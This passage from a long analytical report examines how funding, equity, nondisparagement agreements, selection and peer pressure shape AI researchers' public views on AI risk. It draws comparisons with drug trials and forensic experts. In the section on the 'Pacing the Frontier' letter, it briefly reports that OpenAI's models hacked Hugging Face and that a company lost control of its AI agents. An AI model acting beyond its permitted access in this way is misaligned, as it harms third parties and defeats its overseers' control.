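A paper can also omit a tie altogether. Hagendorff and Meding found almost no conflict-of-interest statements in machine-learning papers, but they couldn't say how many there should have been. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for a neighbouring field by checking 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors' ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X.

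The study counted three kinds of tie: a job at one of the companies, funding from it, or a paper written with its employees. It identified these from a public database of publications and the companies' award announcements, and checked every job and grant against other sources. A tie was "disclosable" if it fell within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to declare their interests.

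Of the papers, 49% had a disclosable tie to industry, but only 20% showed any such tie in the authors' affiliations, the competing-interest statement or elsewhere. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The figures are so high partly because a whole paper counts if just one author has a tie. Only 21% of individual authors had one, but if ties were scattered at random, 51% of three-author teams would include at least one tied author. The definition is also broad. A Microsoft grant counts even if the paper is about Facebook, and some authors might honestly not regard an earlier paper with a Google employee as a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that a study of one platform can affect its competitors.

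The method misses many corporate ties. The researchers could also check CVs for the academics who edited these papers, and the public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The method also misses shares, consulting and unrestricted gifts. The true proportion of papers with ties is therefore probably above 49%, although many of the missed years may belong to people who already counted as tied.

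The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a company tie. Editors with ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed the editors' ties. So ties are most common among the people with the most influence over what the journals publish.

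Bak-Coleman and colleagues also grouped the papers by shared references and found that company ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation spreads, particularly experiments on why people share false headlines, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Platform companies presumably prefer findings that their users are careless to findings that their platforms' design is harmful. But the researchers can't tell whether companies changed scientists' priorities or supported scientists whose priorities already suited them.

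This matters for how experts rank risks because misinformation is among the worries AI researchers raise most often. An expert who ranks it first could easily have company ties, so company money doesn't necessarily draw researchers away from present-day harms. It might instead affect whom they blame for those harms.

Two members of the team, whose work is auditing company ties, declared ties of their own. Google and Meta had each paid for accommodation at a conference, and Microsoft had funded their research centre.

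### Citations, computing power and careers

Some incentives involve no sponsor. Aitken and colleagues read 100 papers from a leading 2022 NLP conference and found that 87 used a pre-trained model, a system that someone else has already trained on large amounts of text. Companies make nearly all of these models, since training even a fairly modest one could cost well over $1 million. Industry produced only 13.3% of the papers in the field's archive that year, but more than three times that share of the models, datasets and benchmark results that the 100 papers relied on.

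A professor who has never received a company grant may therefore still depend on a company's product, and no funding statement will show it. She might choose questions that the available models can answer, or hesitate to criticise a company that could withdraw access. Aitken and colleagues stress that their results don't prove that industry has captured the field, since useful collaboration could produce the same figures. Their count of industry papers also depends on the definition, falling from 44 if one company author is enough to 23 if a majority is required.

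The publication record also doesn't show where researchers hope to work in the future. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A doctoral student who hopes to join them has a reason to publish the kind of work companies hire for, years before any company pays her. A student who hopes to work at a nonprofit safety organisation has a similar reason to write about extinction.

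Researchers also gain when other people think their speciality is urgent. Grant applicants have to explain why their problem matters, and very few win funding by saying that another problem matters more. This applies equally to researchers who study biased hiring software and those who study rogue AI. If the incentive were strong enough to change what experts believe, we would expect them to rank the risks in their own field highest.

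Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence against this in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Survey respondents rated the likelihood and severity of four risks, including the loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Technical researchers, governance researchers, and those who study AI's effects on society, such as social scientists, largely agreed, except that governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent.

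The evidence is weak because the three groups had only 25 to 32 members each, so the survey could have missed moderate differences. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through a conference for both safety and ethics researchers, which probably attracts people who take both kinds of risk seriously. A technical researcher might work on either bias or loss of control, so discipline is only a rough guide to speciality.

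The groups disagreed more about methods. Technical researchers placed less value on studies with human participants than researchers who study AI's social effects did. This could indirectly influence priorities, because an expert who trusts automated tests more than interviews may consider a risk measured by tests better established than one that people describe in interviews.

Some interviewees described pressure from supervisors and colleagues. A doctoral student whose supervisor wanted to build artificial general intelligence planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another feared that colleagues would dismiss her as doing "'woman' research" if she studied human participants. Cost also affects which topics researchers can study. One participant said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another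 lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000.

Most respondents in the survey did not report strong career pressure, however. Asked about barriers to research with human participants, on a scale from 0 (not impactful) to 4 (highly impactful), they rated the effect on their careers at 0.93 and the effect on publication at 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. The questions covered only this kind of research, and a researcher who feels free to run interviews could still feel unable to tell her colleagues that she thinks they are working on the wrong risk.

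### Safety and ethics researchers who seldom write together

Colleagues can influence a researcher's priorities, as funders can. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected papers using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, then had a language model check whether each paper belonged. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They also labelled each author as safety, ethics or both, according to the author's papers.

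Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among safety and ethics researchers were between members of the same camp. If researchers chose co-authors at random, about half would be. Chains of co-authors linked only 16.9% of pairs from different camps within five steps, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random.

The 83.1% probably exaggerates the separation between safety and ethics researchers. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who have written only two papers, both together, will always get the same label. Some of the agreement is therefore built into the method. The calculation also doesn't seem to include a separate group for authors with a mixture of safety and ethics work, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. The separate rates for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%)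 combine to exactly 83.1% if every collaborator belongs to one of the two camps, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp.

They also describe the links between the camps as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people is what we would expect in any network where some authors write far more papers than others.

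The study supports the claim that the camps mostly work apart, but it doesn't explain why. People may choose co-authors who already agree with them, or may come to agree with the people they work with. Funders could also be keeping the camps apart, since one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference they had attended. Another interviewee blamed the difficulty of meeting the right people, and a third thought the two communities had similar goals. Roytburg and Miller didn't record who funded the papers, so their data can't show whether funding contributes to the separation.

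### What the text of papers could add

These studies measure what researchers write about, whom they cite and which ties they leave out, but not how they rank risks. A researcher may publish ten papers on fairness because she has a good dataset, yet worry most about war. Almost any keyword count would misclassify the doctoral student who disguised a thesis topic.

Text analysis could get closer by looking for sentences in which authors compare risks, such as by calling one more urgent than another. Researchers could then check whether these claims change after an author's first company grant, safety fellowship or defence contract. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing periods or subfields that have a lot of industry involvement to those that have little. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend studying how papers on the same topic differ in framing and findings, which could show, for example,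 whether authors with company ties are more likely to blame users for misinformation.

Testing whether funding predicts how papers rank AI risks would be harder than counting keywords. A keyword count can't distinguish a paper that ranks extinction first from one that mentions it only to dismiss it, and many papers never compare risks at all. When a paper with eight authors does, the ranking may reflect only the view of whoever wrote the introduction. Linking statements to funding also requires records of named people's ties, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues withheld theirs because they couldn't make them anonymous.

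Even a perfect analysis of publications would measure only what authors say in public. Authors write introductions for reviewers and funders, so a researcher with a new grant might change her vocabulary without changing her opinions.

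## Pay, equity and nondisparagement agreements at AI companies

Surveys reach few employees of frontier AI companies, so outsiders have to judge these experts' views mostly from their public statements. Because of their pay and contracts, employees can lose money for saying some things.

### How shares make speech costly

Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. Business Insider describes employees accepting a lower starting salary in exchange for shares that could be worth millions if the company succeeds. Employees earn the shares gradually by staying, a process called vesting, and a company may set a minimum period before any vest. At Anthropic this period is six months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

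Suppose an engineer receives $1.2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, with a six-month minimum. If she leaves after five months, she gets nothing. If she leaves after two years, she keeps $600,000 and loses the rest. Losing unvested shares is normal when someone quits, but the prospect of losing them also makes her careful about saying anything that could get her fired.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so staff often wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy shares at a set price. If the company chooses who takes part, it can keep a critic from selling her shares. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who was "stressing" about locked-up OpenAI equity that made up a huge proportion of his net worth. He had already left to start his own company, so an expert's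 financial tie to an employer can outlast the job.

A company can also buy silence directly with a nondisparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise it. This goes further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets. A former employee bound only by confidentiality can call the company reckless as long as she doesn't reveal secrets such as how it trains its models. A nondisparagement agreement forbids that criticism even if she bases it entirely on newspaper reports.

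We should expect ordinary staff to worry more about their contracts and executives to worry more about the share price. If the engineer with $600,000 of vested shares criticised her company and its value fell by 1%, she would lose $6,000. If the company could cancel her shares in return, she would lose all $600,000. An executive with $5 billion of shares would lose $50 million from the same 1% fall, and he has a say in what the exit papers contain.

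### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the agreement, found that even admitting it existed would violate it (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). People who refused to sign risked losing vested equity. Business Insider reports that an employment lawyer told Vox this threat was "egregious and unusual".

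The threat might not have held up in court. A contract usually requires each side to give something in return for a new promise, and OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. But a departing employee would have had to risk her shares to make that argument.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published leaked papers, including April 2023 incorporation documents for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those documents, which Altman had signed, gave that company sweeping power over former employees' shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had also signed such documents.

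A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read every clause. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the declaration in support of a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and he now works for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. He has a conflict of interest, but he was in a position to hear what Altman told staff.

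OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and told former employees that it was releasing them from their nondisparagement obligations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined in 2022, had already left without signing a nondisparagement agreement. TIME puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. After OpenAI's reversal, he may have lost nothing by refusing, but he couldn't have known that at the time.

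The case shows that OpenAI had a powerful way to silence former employees, but not how many of them had criticisms to make. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed. The silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were satisfied with its safety work.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. The risks they listed ranged from entrenched inequality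 and misinformation to human extinction, so the protections could have helped people in both main camps of the debate.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

### Whistleblower law and company promises

The 2024 signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California has since closed part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also give employees a way to report such dangers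 anonymously within the company.

The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher who trains models and posts his fears on social media would probably not qualify. An employee who thinks that a model treats poor people unfairly would probably not qualify either, unless she could show that it broke some other law. The Act therefore makes it a little safer to report extreme risks than present-day harms.

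In addition to OpenAI's reversal, Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use nondisparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But a company can change its own policy at any time. thezvi reports that the AI researcher Alex Turner called for whistleblower protections in a statement for a recent Senate hearing on rogue AI, which suggests he thinks the current rules are too weak.

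### What silencing and marketing each predict

According to one popular account, employees of AI companies understate the risks of AI while they work there, because they could lose shares, their job or their colleagues' goodwill by speaking candidly. A nearly opposite account, also popular, is that the companies overstate dramatic risks to attract investors and to win rules that hurt smaller competitors.

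| Who is speaking | If silencing dominates | If marketing dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Calmer in public than in private, and calmer under their own names than anonymously | More alarmed in public than in private |
| People who have left | More alarmed once they can speak freely | Calmer once they have no shares to promote |
| Executives | Soften their fears for the press and investors | Stress dramatic future dangers and ask for rules that rivals would struggle to meet |

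The two accounts can also be combined. A company might welcome talk of a future danger that only governments can manage, while discouraging staff from saying that its current models are unsafe or that it should stop building them. Employees would then risk more by making specific criticisms than by raising general alarm. To tell the accounts apart, we need to look at what people said and whether it suited their employers.

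### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter whose backers the Stanford Review investigated. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not yet call for a slowdown.

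A launch-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026) contains 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Willison reports that the total had reached 1,324 by early August.

Over a thousand insiders signed the open letter, but these companies employ many more people. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints Andrew Trask's calculation comparing the number of signatories with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

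| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These figures are rough. Trask counted signatories by searching the text of the website, and LinkedIn's totals include recruiters and salespeople, who may have had no contact with the organisers. The Google row is the least reliable because its signatories come from all over Google, including the cloud business, and the whole company has many times 10,219 employees.

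The 4% signature rate shows only that at least 4% were willing to sign the letter. Those who didn't sign may not have disagreed with it, since some probably never saw it, others avoid petitions, and foreign staff on work visas may prefer not to lobby the government. thezvi notes that the organisers seem to have focused on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

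The differences between companies are more informative. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both before resigning from Anthropic in September, described a similar contrast in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. This is one man's impression, and selection could explain the contrast. Coxon himself joined Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

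Believers in the marketing account can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the reply of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals and that governments should not let them "form a safety cartel", though he thinks many of their views on safety are genuine. In the same article, Kristy Loke called the timing very suspicious because Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price.

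A simpler explanation for the timing is that a company had just lost control of its AI agents. Sinofsky's objection is stronger as a charge of inconsistency than of insincerity. If each company expects its rivals to carry on, stopping alone could hurt it badly and barely slow the field. Someone who is truly frightened might therefore ask for a common rule, though someone seeking a cartel would ask for one too.

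On the silencing account, the letter's mild wording is its most revealing feature. Nate Soares of MIRI accused its drafters of "softpedaling" because they began by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed", when he thinks experts really disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. thezvi supports the letter and agrees that it was deliberately vague so that more people would sign. In a personal comment beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that humanity had to slow down to survive.

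This wording makes the letter a poor measure of which risks its signatories rank highest, because people could sign with equal conviction whether they put cyberattacks, mass unemployment or extinction first. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree with each other in their comments.

The letter's anonymous signatures fit fairly well with the view that AI companies silence their employees. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter demanding whistleblower protection did so anonymously. In 2026, when OpenAI approved, only 24% of signatories across all the companies withheld their names. However, the two groups asked for different things, and the public had become much more receptive to such warnings in between.

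Meta fits neither account well. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values" and complained that the companies behind such warnings talk too much of doom, according to The Next Web. Yet 62 Meta employees, including chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, had signed by launch day. If employers decided what staff say, Zhao would not have signed. Nor was Meta spreading fear to advertise its products, since its chief executive complained about such talk.

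### Resignations from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The September 2026 departures are a better test, because the two accounts lead to opposite predictions about people who leave. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and when he resigned he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested.

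Marketing can't easily explain this. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and two more months of work would have earned him his first shares. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which gave him a small reason to attack Anthropic, but he attacked OpenAI just as hard. Fame also seems an unlikely motive, although his post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. Few people could count on that in advance, and accusing his last two employers of endangering humanity was a risky way to seek it.

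His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, which someone inventing a scandal probably would not have volunteered. He said he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. This is the most direct evidence for the silencing account's prediction about executives, but it comes from one person who had just left in protest, and no outsider can check the private conversations.

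Three people who left Google DeepMind have also raised concerns about AI. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels worked on safety. Chughtai left because he feared that humanity was running out of time. According to the Free Press Journal, Engels left to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and warned that current systems might not be aligned well enough to improve themselves safely. Robert O'Callahan's team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He wrote that he had enjoyed the work and loved the people but had to quit because AI was already progressing too fast, as thezvi reports.

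All four men had signed the July letter while still employed, so none of them had hidden his worry until he left. But they expressed it more strongly afterwards. In July Coxon signed the statement that there was "a real risk" of AI outrunning human control, and six weeks later he was talking about gambling with lives. This fits the silencing account, but the July wording wasn't his own, and he may have become more worried in the meantime.

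Equity probably put less pressure on the people leaving Google. Mills noted that, before Coxon, the Google researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Google's shares also trade publicly, so shareholders don't need a tender offer to sell them. If Google's staff were reluctant to speak, something other than equity probably held them back, such as the need for permission or the disapproval of colleagues.

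Engels's move also shows how people reading a survey could mistake selection for influence. He already worried about losing control of AI while Google was paying him, but a survey next year would list him as a nonprofit researcher with that worry, and a critic might attribute it to METR's donors.

### Why leavers are not a random sample

People who resign differ from people who stay, and those who publicly explain why they left differ from those who don't. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are very worried about extinction. Over a year, 50 of the worried employees leave, and so do 50 of the other 900. Half of the leavers would be very worried, compared with about 6% of the 900 people who remain, even though nobody had changed their mind or kept quiet about their views.

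Publicity widens the gap. If 40 of the 50 worried leavers give interviews about the danger, and only two of the others say publicly that they think it is exaggerated, 95% of the leavers the public hears from will be very worried. Ho, an example of the other kind of leaver, spoke to Fortune about his new business and how hard it is for AI companies to capture the value they create, and interviews like that don't go viral.

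This has probably happened at OpenAI. In August 2024 Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His count was unofficial, but if it was about right, OpenAI's remaining staff would have sounded less worried about these risks on average, whatever their contracts allowed them to say.

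The Palisade Research interviews have the same weakness, since most of the speakers had left their companies. thezvi thinks that, among current staff, those at Anthropic face the most discouragement from speaking. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at the highest rate, so he is probably not describing general hostility to talk of risk. The company may be happy for staff to endorse an agreed statement but wary of what they might say in an hour-long interview.

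### Staff who criticise and stay

Some senior people have said damaging things without resigning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

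These statements are evidence against a strong version of the silencing claim, at least for senior staff. A company would find it hard to dismiss its chief scientist for expressing a safety concern, but a junior engineer can't rely on the same protection. The statements also make poor advertising, since customers and investors presumably prefer a company with a plan. A critic could answer that any alarming statement makes AI look powerful, but then no statement could count as evidence against the marketing explanation, so that explanation wouldn't help us interpret any of them.

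Pachocki's remark suits OpenAI better than Hubinger's suits Anthropic. Hubinger made an admission about his own employer, while Pachocki said that "no lab" has solved the problem, which spreads the blame across the industry and supports the case for a common rule.

Staff have also opposed their employers over current government uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter urging limits on military AI. Employees signed it while their companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement with the US government that Anthropic had rejected, so they were asking their employers to turn down business. Hundreds of signatories are harder to punish than one critic, which may be why staff criticise employers more often in letters than in interviews.

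The 2026 evidence best fits the combined account. Companies have supported general warnings that lead to rules for everyone, and insiders who make more specific accusations have tended to be very senior or about to leave. The people with the least to gain from pretending to be afraid have been the most alarmed, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that staff are pretending.

### Money from share sales

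Equity may soon also influence the debate through what its holders choose to fund. In *The Flood*, Leicht predicts that many people who care deeply about AI safety will become very rich when their companies go public, and that many might spend money on changing government policy. He does not estimate how much. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. He did not name the causes.

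If the 533 Anthropic employees on the launch-day list each gave even $1 million to AI safety, the total would be about one and a half times what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025. Researchers would then depend less on a single funder, but more on people who had all worked at the same company and might be reluctant to fund criticism of it.

Leicht worries that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington could use the money, and that they mostly share one strategy. His example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan over it. Leicht liked the draft, so he is not neutral about the campaign, but he is probably right that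 a donor who would have accepted the bargain had few groups to support.

Donations will therefore only roughly indicate what these employees believe. A gift to a safety group will show that the donor cared about AI risk before the money arrived, as Michael Cohen's donation to political committees did. It may not show which risk the donor ranks first, because someone most worried about cyberattacks and someone most worried about extinction may give to the same group.

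Gifts of shares could also create new conflicts of interest. A charity that keeps donated Anthropic shares instead of selling them at once will have a stake in the company, as Moskovitz's foundation does.

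## Experiments, models and tests that separate selection from influence

Medicine and law have relied on paid experts for much longer than AI has, and researchers in both fields have better evidence about how payment affects experts' conclusions. Medical researchers have compared thousands of drug trials by sponsor. Psychologists went further by assigning each expert to a side in an experiment, so the experts couldn't choose a side they already agreed with.

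### Drug trials and passive smoking

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-funded drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

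| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |

If 60% of independently funded studies found that a drug worked, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that 76% of industry-sponsored studies did. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

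The industry studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets the real treatment. Cochrane therefore blames biases that the standard checks do not detect.

But trials were not randomly assigned to sponsors. A company may pay for a large trial only after a drug has done well in small ones, while a public funder may prefer to test drugs whose effects are uncertain. Industry trials would then succeed more often without anyone distorting a result. This explains the first row of the table better than the third. Choosing better drugs should improve a paper's results as well as its conclusions, yet the conclusions of industry-sponsored papers were less likely to match their own data. Either the money influenced how scientists wrote up their findings, or companies picked scientists who were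 already inclined to interpret results generously.

Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, show a similar mismatch. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, even though the others measured larger benefits. The difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

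Newer trials also tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Outside partners may have made companies more careful, or may have joined trials whose outcome was less certain.

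The strongest association comes from research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors, who didn't know who had written each article or what the study was testing, rated the quality of the reviews. Of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking is harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year, industry affiliation was the only factor associated with that conclusion.

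The odds ratio was 88.4, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. If one in ten unaffiliated reviews called passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about nine in ten affiliated reviews did. Even at the bottom of the interval, affiliation predicts a review's conclusion far better than type of employer predicts anything in the surveys of AI experts.

Barnes and Bero can't show whether the tie or the opinion came first. They counted as affiliated any author who had taken industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities, and a tobacco company organising a symposium would naturally invite scientists who already doubted the danger.

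The tobacco industry's internal documents show that it both recruited outside scientists and restricted the findings of its own. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes notes of a 1988 meeting in London about a Philip Morris plan to set up teams of scientists, organised partly by American lawyers, to "keep the controversy alive". At Brown & Williamson, another tobacco company, lawyers controlled who saw internal scientific reports. A 1986 memo by the company's counsel advised its affiliate to "cease producing information" abroad that could help people suing. The lawyers could have decided which results came out without changing any scientist's opinions.

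The American Cancer Society and a University of California programme on tobacco-related disease supported Bero's own work, and she co-wrote the Cochrane review, so these findings are less independent of one another than they look. But anyone can check the tobacco documents. We also know that the affiliated reviewers were wrong, because later evidence confirmed that passive smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody can yet check whether AI experts' rankings are right.

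### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review files on the same offenders and score the offenders with two common risk-assessment tools. They randomly assigned each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them.

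The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes a realistic set-up. The researchers offered experienced experts a two-day workshop in exchange for agreeing to do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly working through a large batch of cases. Weeks later the experts returned, met a real attorney and scored four files, unaware that everyone had the same four.

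Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. The experts were randomly assigned to sides, so selection can't explain the gap. The experiment therefore shows influence on professional judgment, which the drug reviews and the tobacco study can't show.

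The experiment doesn't show that money alone was responsible for the bias, since both groups were paid and the difference between them was whom they thought they were helping. It also doesn't show whether the experts believed their scores or reported what the client would like. Murrie said that not every expert showed the bias and that most people in the profession try to be objective.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. They randomly told participants that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.060), but the evidence participants found most compelling did (p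 = 0.047). Participants assigned to the defence stressed more evidence against the allegation.

The hiring party accounted for a similarly small share of the variation in these two results, 3.6% and 3.9%, although only one was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. More than half the participants were students, and none had a client who might hire them again, so the experiment may understate the effect on professionals. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that used the same materials, only one of which found the bias.

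The effect in Murrie and colleagues' experiment was reportedly clearer on the less standardised of the two tools, a checklist of psychopathic traits. This should worry anyone who relies on experts' rankings of AI risks. An expert who ranks the risk of discrimination against the risk of extinction has no scoring manual, so she has even more room to lean towards a client without noticing.

Selection happens in the same profession. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey mailed to 962 psychologists interested in forensic work. Neal analysed the 206 who practised where the death penalty was legal and who said whose requests they would accept in a capital case. She also measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9.

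| Would accept work from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the defence, or only the defence and the court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Only the court | 6 | 3.24 |
| Anyone | 140 | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |

No expert was willing to work only for the prosecution, but the strongest opponents of the death penalty tended to work only for the defence or to refuse capital cases. The experts available to prosecutors are therefore somewhat more favourable to the death penalty than the profession as a whole, even before any lawyer has spoken to them.

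Most of these psychologists (68%) would take work from anyone, so the filter was weak. Neal also asked about attitudes and willingness in the same questionnaires, which may have encouraged consistent answers, and she measured which cases people said they would take rather than which they took. Still, the two studies together suggest that influence can widen a gap that selection has already created. The filter may be stronger for AI companies than for prosecutors, since a researcher who thinks building advanced AI is reckless has an obvious reason not to apply.

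### Changing a field without changing minds

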